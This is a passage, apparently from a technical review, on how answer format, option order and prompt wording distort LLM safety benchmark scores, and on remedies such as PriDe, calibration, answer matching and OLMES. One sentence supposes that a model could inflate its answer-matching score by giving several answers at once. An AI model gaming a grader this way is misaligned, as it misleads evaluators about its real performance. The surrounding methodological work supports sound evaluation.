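Only the over-refusal result was similar under both methods. The keyword search created the fall in agreement, reversed the sign of the DeepSeek result, made leakage look nine times as common, and exaggerated the differences between types of model. Gringras attributes these discrepancies to the search misclassifying long agentic reasoning as partial compliance. This kind of error is especially harmful in a format study because it most affects the formats that produce long replies.

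The judge is also an imperfect reference. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.35 between the keyword search and the judge, and 0.86 between the judge and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6. But when GPT-5.2 rescored a small sample from the same two benchmarks, its kappa with the existing labels was only 0.49. The keyword search was the outlier, though none of these checks used human graders.

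### Errors in reading the answer

Scoring a test with lettered answers can also go wrong, because a program has to find the letter in the reply. In one of Gringras's tests of agent frameworks, the program searched for any single capital letter and mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer in replies such as "I can determine that". This created a 48-point gap between two frameworks, one of which tended to give long replies and the other single letters. Restricting the search to valid answer letters cut the gap to 15 points. In the main study, reading the last valid answer in a reply instead of the first raised Llama 4's score on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%, because Llama 4 often discussed several options before choosing one.

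The evaluation also needs a rule for scoring unreadable answers. Counting them as failures suits a product that depends on readable answers, while excluding them better shows what the model chose. Reporting both scores is easy, and they sometimes lead to different conclusions. On the lettered benchmarks, the ReAct scaffold lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as failures and raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded.

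*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic answer extraction with human reading. The researchers ran eight small models on a corrected version of MMLU, and four annotators recorded the intended answer in 1,000 replies. The table shows each method's agreement with the annotators, measured as kappa multiplied by 100. xFinder, here in its 8-billion-parameter version, is a language model trained to extract answers.

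| Prompt | Text patterns | First-token probability | xFinder | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer rule | 90.7 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reason first | 84.3 | not applicable | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Fixed answer format | 97.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Worked examples | 97.3 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

Every automatic method agreed less with the human annotators when the model could write freely, while the annotators still agreed almost perfectly with one another. The replies were therefore clear enough to a reader, and the drop in agreement came from how the automatic methods extracted the answers.

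Extraction errors changed the apparent effect of the format. When text patterns were used to extract answers, average accuracy was 57.6% with reasoning first and 57.7% with a fixed answer format, so reasoning seemed not to help. With xFinder, accuracy was 60.3% and 58.0%, respectively. The text patterns had failed to find an answer in 8.2% of the replies with reasoning, compared with 0.6% of the fixed-format replies. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and newer ones may follow answer rules more reliably, but the comparison is easy to repeat on any model.

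Some replies have no single intended answer. Molfese and colleagues describe replies whose reasoning supports C but which end with A, and others that give the letter of one option with the text of another. Evaluators should decide in advance how to count these, since a program that reads only the letter will classify them without any warning. They should also read the replies even if they run a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many defensible choices. Gringras's specification curve did not detect the error with the pronoun "I", but comparing the raw outputs did.

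### Showing that a format makes little difference

Evaluators can check whether two formats are interchangeable in the same way that Gringras compared scaffolds. An *equivalence test* starts from a margin $\Delta$, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The usual version, two one-sided tests, concludes that the formats are equivalent if the data rule out gaps beyond the margin in both directions:

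$$\frac{\hat{d} + \Delta}{SE} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\Delta - \hat{d}}{SE} > 1.645$$

This amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. In the worked example, if the ten regraded items had been right only by letter, the gap would be 3 points, with a 90% interval from about −1.5 to 7.5. With a margin of 2 points, the evaluator would have shown neither a difference nor equivalence, and should report that.

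A result can also be both statistically significant and equivalent. The 90% interval for Gringras's ReAct scaffold ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points. It excludes zero, so the scaffold probably did lower the score, but the loss is well within the 2-point margin, which Gringras chose as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. How much a 2-point drop increases failures depends on the baseline, though. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of failures, while a fall from 70% to 68% raises it by a fifteenth.

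Equivalence takes many items to prove. If a share $q$ of items changes between formats and the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of success requires roughly

$$n = \frac{q\,(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $q = 0.15$, this comes to about 3,200 items for a 2-point margin and about 510 for a 5-point margin. Few safety benchmarks have enough items to meet the 2-point margin with a single model.

### Dividing up the variance

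*Variance decomposition* divides the differences among scores between their sources. In a balanced design, the share for a source $A$ is its sum of squares divided by the total:

$$\eta^2_A = \frac{SS_A}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

The sum of squares for format is the squared difference between each format's average and the overall average, added up over all the answers. In the original worked example, the format averages are 0.80 and 0.72 and the overall average is 0.76, so $SS_F = 200 \times (0.04^2 + 0.04^2) = 0.64$. The total sum of squares over the 400 answers is $400 \times 0.76 \times 0.24 = 72.96$.

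| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 52.96 | 72.6% |
| Format | 0.64 | 0.9% |
| Item by format, and noise | 19.36 | 26.5% |

An 8-point format effect thus accounts for less than 1% of the variance. A small share of the variance can hide a large effect, as it did for scaffolds in Gringras's study, so evaluators should also report the gap in points. The last row combines real item-by-format effects with run-to-run noise, and only repeated runs can separate them.

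Generalised linear mixed models suit right-or-wrong scores better than a plain sum does. NIST tested them on results from 22 commercial language models on three benchmarks and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute offers HiBayES, a Bayesian framework for data with repeated runs grouped by item and items grouped by subject area. Either approach can include format as another term.

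### The generalisability coefficient

The *generalisability coefficient*, $G$, estimates how well a ranking of models would survive a change of format. It extends the earlier formula for the reliability of a one-format test. With $n_F$ formats and no other source of error,

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MF}/n_F}$$

As before, $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between models and $\sigma^2_{MF}$ is the variance of the model-by-format interaction. A value of 1 means that the models would have the same order and the same gaps under another set of similar formats, and a value of 0 means that the current averages would not help predict either.

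The hypothetical models Alder and Birch illustrate both extremes. When format shifted their scores equally, there was no interaction, and $G$ is 1. With the interaction, the mean square for models is 16 and the mean square for the interaction is 36. The estimate of the model variance is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_M = \frac{MS_M - MS_{MF}}{n_F} = \frac{16 - 36}{2} = -10$$

A variance cannot be negative, so analysts normally set a negative estimate to zero, which makes $G$ zero too. Alder still has the higher average, but the results from these two formats give no good reason to expect it to lead in others.

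Gringras calculated $G$ for the average safety score of five models over four scaffold set-ups ($S$) and four benchmarks ($B$), using

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MB}}{n_B} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MSB}}{n_S n_B}}$$

The result was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Taken at face value, it means that about a quarter of the variance in the models' averages reflects stable differences between them. The reported variances imply that the models' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

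The interval is too wide for the estimate to mean much. It runs from values at which the average score is useless for ranking models to values at which it is quite dependable. Gringras produced the interval by drawing five models at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. Each draw contains only 3.4 different models on average, so a precise estimate was unlikely. The estimate also changed with the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include a sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions.

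Nobody has shown that the average score is reliable, so these results support Gringras's advice not to base release decisions on it, but they do not show that it is unreliable. A low $G$ would also be unsurprising, because the average combines bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, and a model can do well on one and badly on another without any measurement error. The figure also does not measure the effect of answer format, which was not one of the factors. To measure that effect, an evaluator would have to give the same items to many models in several formats.

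### How many formats are enough

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) made the case for testing more than one prompt in *State of What Art?*. They tested 20 models with many paraphrases of each task's instructions and found that the choice of paraphrase affected both scores and rankings. They recommended using the average over prompts for a general comparison of models, and the best score for a developer who will tune the prompt for one product.

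Testing every prompt on every item takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested each prompt on only some of the items and used a statistical model to estimate the missing results. This method could estimate the distribution of MMLU scores over 100 prompt templates with about as much computation as two ordinary runs.

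The number of prompts an evaluator needs depends on the size of the interaction. Rearranging the formula for $G$ gives the number required for a target reliability $R$:

$$n_F \ge \frac{R}{1-R} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{MF}}{\sigma^2_M}$$

| Interaction variance ÷ model variance | Prompts for $R = 0.8$ | Prompts for $R = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 27 |

One prompt can be enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, because the variance between models is large. Ranking several models of similar ability may take dozens of prompts. A pilot that runs all the models on a few prompts gives a rough estimate of the ratio of variance between models to variance between prompts.

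When a single failure could be serious, as with instructions for making a weapon, the evaluator is looking for the prompts that produce the worst results, not for an average. An evaluator who chooses wordings at random needs 22 for a 90% chance of including at least one from the worst tenth. Someone deliberately searching for a wording that causes a failure will do better than random sampling, so even 22 results without a failure give limited reassurance.

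These calculations apply to interchangeable wordings, not to different output formats, which Messing would not combine in a single average. It is sensible to test at least the output format that users will see and any other format in which the evaluator wants to publish or compare scores.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance acknowledges the problem but does not seem to require matched formats. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what a benchmark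 covers.

The draft accepts, in a passage that Princeton University quotes, that an analysis may not account for prompt format and that this can introduce random or systematic variation. The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses. The Princeton researchers wanted more, including tests with reworded prompts and a report of how much the results change. Gringras notes that neither the draft nor the EU's AI Act requires evaluators to test safety in paired formats.

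The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. The guidance calls for evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and judges' decisions, along with prompt templates and scoring settings, and to check judges against people on a representative sample. An outsider could use such records to find many of the errors described above. But the guidance mainly covers capability tests and leaves out agents and tests of how a model tends to behave. It therefore doesn't cover sycophancy, which had the largest format gap in Gringras's experiment.

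The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. An appendix to it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A format confound threatens internal validity because the score does not reflect the property the evaluation is meant to measure, and testing in a format that users never encounter threatens external validity. A developer could therefore reasonably use matched-format results to help meet these requirements, even without a specific rule on format.

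Gringras reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use agent scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities, but that the bias, sycophancy and truthfulness scores in model cards still come from direct calls. Gringras proposes that every safety benchmark report scores for both lettered and open-ended answers, and calls a score in one format alone "uninterpretable". That goes too far for a product with a single known format, because a well-graded test in that format is the most relevant evidence. The proposal is more persuasive for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot know how customers will use them.

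## Methods that reduce format effects and what they cost

Reporting a score for each format shows how much the format matters but does not reduce its effect. Evaluators can try to reduce it by correcting the model's answers, changing the test, or training the model on the format first. Each method takes computing time or leaves fewer usable questions, and some also change what the score measures.

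### Averaging over option orders

The most direct remedy for selection bias is to ask each question with its options in several orders and average the results. For an option $o_i$, Zheng and colleagues average the probability of whichever letter the option has in each order $I$:

$$\tilde{P}(o_i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{I \in \mathcal{I}} P(\text{letter of } o_i \text{ in order } I)$$

Full permutation uses every possible order of the answer options, which takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. Cyclic rotation moves every option along by one place each time, so it needs only four runs for four options, and it balances preferences for both letters and positions.

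Rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbours. If London comes right after Paris in the original list, it does so in three of the four rotations, compared with six of the 24 possible orders. This probably matters little, since Zheng and colleagues got similar results with other sets of orders that paired each option with each letter once.

Averaging also changes some answers the model gave with high confidence, and sometimes selects the option the model had ranked last. The averaged answer can therefore differ from what a user would get by asking once.

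Option order still affects recent models. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reversing the options changed GPT-6.1-sol's choice on 170 of 1,700 questions, although it got only six more right overall. Some of those choices would probably have changed on a second run in the same order. Each option kept its label when it moved, so a preference for particular letters cannot explain the rest.

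The same study tested voting over eight orders with Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a supplied list of candidates instead of writing an answer. Jev 1.14 got 840 questions wrong in the original order and 1,079 wrong in at least one of the eight, though its accuracy stayed near 50% in every order. Voting raised accuracy only modestly, and many answers were wrong even when all eight runs agreed. Averaging can remove the effect of order, but it doesn't correct errors caused by missing knowledge.

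### Estimating a letter preference and dividing it out

Estimating the model's preference once and correcting every answer for it takes less compute. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced an early version, *contextual calibration*, in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They asked GPT-3 to label film reviews as positive or negative, then replaced the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but in one example GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

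Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label for an empty input. If the model gives the empty input 61.8% "Positive" and 38.2% "Negative", a review that scores 60% positive gets 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so its label changes to "Negative". The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and needs only a few extra runs per prompt.

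Its weakness is that "N/A" may not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, so the model leans towards saying yes. Dividing by the probabilities from that input introduces a new bias.

PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, avoids this problem by using real questions. It assumes that the observed probability of letter $d_i$ is proportional to a preference for the letter multiplied by the model's belief in the option beside it:

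$$P_{\text{obs}}(d_i \mid q, I) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q)\; P_{\text{debiased}}(o_{I(i)} \mid q)$$

Here $o_{I(i)}$ is the option beside letter $d_i$ in order $I$. Over a full rotation, every option appears beside every letter. If we average the logarithms, the beliefs about the options therefore add the same amount to each letter and cancel, leaving the preference:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{I \in \mathcal{I}} \log P_{\text{obs}}(d_i \mid q, I)\right)$$

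PriDe averages the model's preference for each answer letter over a small sample of questions. Every other question then needs only one run. PriDe divides each letter's probability in that run by the letter's average preference and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a question has two options, Paris and Lyon.

| Order | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| A is Paris, B is Lyon | 0.90 | 0.10 |
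| A is Lyon, B is Paris | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Estimated preference | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Dividing by the preference gives Paris a probability of 0.75 in both orders. If the model gives A 0.60 and B 0.40 on a new question, the corrected values are 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 and 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6, so the answer changes from A to B.

The savings are large. For 1,000 four-option questions, the number of runs is as follows.

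| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1,000 |
| PriDe, estimated on 5% of questions | 1,150 |
| Cyclic rotation | 4,000 |
| Full permutation | 24,000 |

Across 20 models from 2023 or earlier, PriDe reduced bias more than either kind of permutation when each used the same small amount of compute. The estimated preference was stable whether it came from 2% or 20% of the questions. PriDe mostly changed answers the model was unsure about, usually to the model's second choice, and corrected more answers than it made wrong. A preference estimated on one subject also worked on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

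PriDe needs the probability of each letter, which many commercial services do not provide. For GPT-3.5, Zheng and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities by sampling 100 answers, which removes most of the cost advantage. The method also assumes that a model's preference for certain letters does not depend on the content or order of the options. It corrects only the choice among letters, so a model can still use clues in the options.

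### Free answers graded against a reference

Removing the answer options deals with both letter preferences and the clues the options contain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, showed why the clues matter by training a small model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the questions. It scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question.

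In *answer matching*, the model receives only the question and writes a reply. A second model then receives the question, the reply and the correct answer, and decides whether the reply matches. This is easier than judging the reply without the correct answer, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

Chandak and colleagues tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check written answers reliably. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's $\pi$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

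| Grading method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judge with no reference answer, DeepSeek V3 | 0.72 |
| Model assesses each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

The value for multiple choice shows that picking the right option, which takes only recognition, is a poor guide to whether the same model can recall the right answer and write it. It does not mean that multiple-choice grading is inaccurate. The values for answer matching do measure grading accuracy, and a very small model graded almost as well as a large one.

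People then graded 800 replies on each of two harder question sets, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Changing the format also changed the rankings of several of the 17 models compared.

With most of the graders tested, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because the savings from shorter replies roughly offset the cost of grading. Models wrote more when a question listed options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options if their answer wasn't among them.

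The greater drawback is losing questions. More than half were too vague without their options or had several acceptable answers. Removing them shifted the test towards science and mathematics, so a score on the remaining questions is not a free-text equivalent of the original score.

Answer matching also makes errors that a program reading a single letter would not. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic pipeline using three judge models for free-text answers agreed with the human majority about 95% of the time. A 5% error rate can create a small gap between two models if most of the errors affect one of them. Checking the matcher against people also misses some mistakes. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the people used the same reference answers as the matcher, so if a reference was wrong,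 both would accept the same wrong reply.

A model could also inflate its answer-matching score by giving several answers at once, which the study did not test. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, because a score that is high only under answer matching would be suspicious.

Many safety tests have no single correct answer to match. For example, a reference answer of "go to the emergency room now" would not settle how to grade a response that advises going only if a glucose reading is high. Sycophancy and refusal tests need a judge with a rubric, so a reference answer cannot reduce the judge's errors.

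### One documented format for everyone

A shared standard makes results comparable without correcting any answers. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *OLMES* after finding conflicting published scores for the same models. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on one leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's own results, while Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and 67.6%. The leaderboard used cloze scoring and Meta used lettered options, but both described the test as "25-shot ARC-Challenge", meaning the prompt contained 25 worked examples.

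OLMES covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and specifies details that published reports often omit. Each prompt contains five hand-picked examples, with the correct answers balanced across the letters. The standard also sets the wording before the question and answer, the space before each letter, the sample of questions, and how to adjust cloze scores for answer length or prior probability.

OLMES requires both lettered and cloze scoring and reports the higher result. Weak base models score near chance with letters, while strong ones do poorly under cloze scoring. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters but 69.0% with cloze scoring.

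Using the higher of the two formats' scores means that some comparisons again mix formats. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES reports 67.3% for Llama 2 13B, from the lettered format, and 54.2% for Llama 2 7B, from cloze scoring. The 13-point gap therefore combines a difference in knowledge with a difference in the ability to use letters. Running both formats also takes more compute, since cloze scoring evaluates each option separately.

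A shared format makes scores reproducible, but it may still suit one model better than another, as Sclar and colleagues found. OLMES covers only base models. A standard for chat models would need to specify the chat template and how to extract answers from written replies.

### Teaching the format before the test

Evaluators can instead train a weak model on the format and then test it with answer letters. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) did this with OLMo-1B, a small base model, in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*. They trained it on 32,000 four-option questions drawn equally from SciQ, a science set, and SWAG, a commonsense set. The table shows accuracy on other tests, including the task in which the prompt states a colour and the model only has to select it.

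| Test | Letters, no examples | Letters, three examples | Cloze | Letters after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, four options | 31.0% | 22.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Colours, ten options | 9.0% | 12.0% | 97.0% | 85.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 24.7% | 24.4% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| HellaSwag | 24.6% | 23.8% | 39.8% | 51.0% |
| PIQA, two options | 51.6% | 46.9% | 73.4% | 62.4% |

Before format training, the model scored near chance when answering with letters, even when the prompt contained the answer. After format training, it matched letters to options well, though less reliably with ten options. The method also helped to compare earlier versions of the model. On ARC-Easy and a test of social commonsense, only the scores measured after format training rose steadily during pretraining.

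Cloze scoring still did better on PIQA and on the colour task with ten options. Learning the format may also explain only part of the improvement. A model trained only on SciQ scored 58.3% on ARC-Easy, while one trained only on SWAG scored 35.3%, partly because the SWAG model learned the answer letters poorly and scored only 67% on the four-colour task. But the SciQ model may also have learned some science, in which case the training changed the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

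Erkan, of Aleph Alpha, describes a lighter method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains ten small vectors on the benchmark's training questions for about 80 steps, which takes around a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters. Training so few vectors is less able to add new facts, but they could still learn patterns in the benchmark, such as which answer letter is most often correct.

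Format training measures what a model can do once it has learned the format. This helps in choosing between training runs, or in checking whether an open model has hazardous knowledge that its trouble using answer letters might hide. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice training for a similar purpose when they tested data filtering.

Training a model on the answer format before testing it is the wrong way to find out how the released model behaves. Training on thousands of questions that always require a letter could make the model less likely to refuse or express doubt, which a safety test may need to measure. The resulting score would come from a modified model that no customer uses.

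Even for hazardous knowledge, a low score after format training does not set an upper limit on a model's ability. The forum post *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* argues that results from training on one prompt format do not give a useful limit on what the model can do when the same information is presented in another format.

### Five methods on the same tasks

Most researchers test their own method under their own conditions, so the methods are hard to compare. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested five methods on eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied only capitalization, separators, spacing and option labels, and used a prompt with two worked examples as the baseline.

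| Method | How it works | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects for each answer's average probability over many questions | Smaller spread on 6 of 8 models, higher accuracy on all 8 |
| Template ensemble | Averages probabilities over several layouts | Smaller spread on 4 of 8, lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalises answers that change when random tokens change | Worst average ranking of the methods compared |
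| Training on varied layouts | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | Much higher accuracy, but smaller spread on only 1 of 8 |
| Training with a consistency penalty | Also penalises different answers to different layouts | Lower accuracy and larger spread than training without the penalty |

Batch calibration did best and needs almost no extra computation, but it assumes that the correct answers are fairly evenly distributed. If 90% of messages in a test are harmless, a good model will usually answer "harmless", and the method will treat part of that as bias. When the researchers made one class 90% of the examples in each task, batch calibration fell behind the baseline in their ranking. Many safety datasets are unbalanced in this way.

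The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. They replaced averaging with a majority vote over answers to several layouts, because outsiders often can't see these models' probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread, single layout | Spread, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | not tested |
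| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

The larger models were much less sensitive to layout, although the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases without lowering average accuracy, but every extra layout requires another run. GPT-4.1's accuracy is surprisingly close to that of the much smaller Qwen model, possibly because of a problem with the grading or the answer key. If so, a small spread would only mean that the same error recurs in every layout.

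### Training models to handle many formats

Studies from 2026 have mostly tried to make the models themselves less sensitive to how prompts are written. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several training methods on four base models with up to 8 billion parameters. Mixing differently worded prompts into the training data usually worked as well as more complicated methods. On the smallest Llama model, it raised the score under the worst prompt from 0.21 to 0.36.

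Even so, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of performance under every method. The scores measure how many words a reply shares with the expected answer, so part of the gap probably comes from correct replies that scored low because they took an unexpected form.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the interaction between the prompt and the example accounted for an average of 54% of the variability in scores on individual examples. A wording that helps with one question may hurt with another, so finding a better prompt for the whole test leaves much of the variation in place. A method that reconciles the conflicting weight updates from different prompts nearly halved the variation on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

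Changes of answer format are harder to overcome than changes of wording. Liu, Zheng and colleagues rewrote 11,842 questions in multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended forms. After training on all four forms, GLM4-9B answered 19.6% of questions correctly in every form, up from 12.1%. A similar amount of training on multiple choice alone improved multiple-choice scores but had little effect on consistency across forms. Heavy training on exam-style questions may therefore raise benchmark scores without much benefit to people who ask the same questions in other ways.

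### Stable scores for formats nobody uses

These remedies can all make a score steadier without making it more relevant to how people use the model. Seleznyov and colleagues recommend comparing option probabilities instead of reading generated answers where possible, because the results vary less. For Gemma 2 9B, this cut the reported variation across layouts from 32 points either side of the average to 3. But a chatbot's users receive generated answers and never see the option probabilities on which the steadier score is based.

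Averaging across output formats has the same limitation. The hypothetical model Alder scored 77% when answering with letters and 63% in free text, so its 70% average doesn't describe its performance in either format, even if that average is perfectly reproducible.
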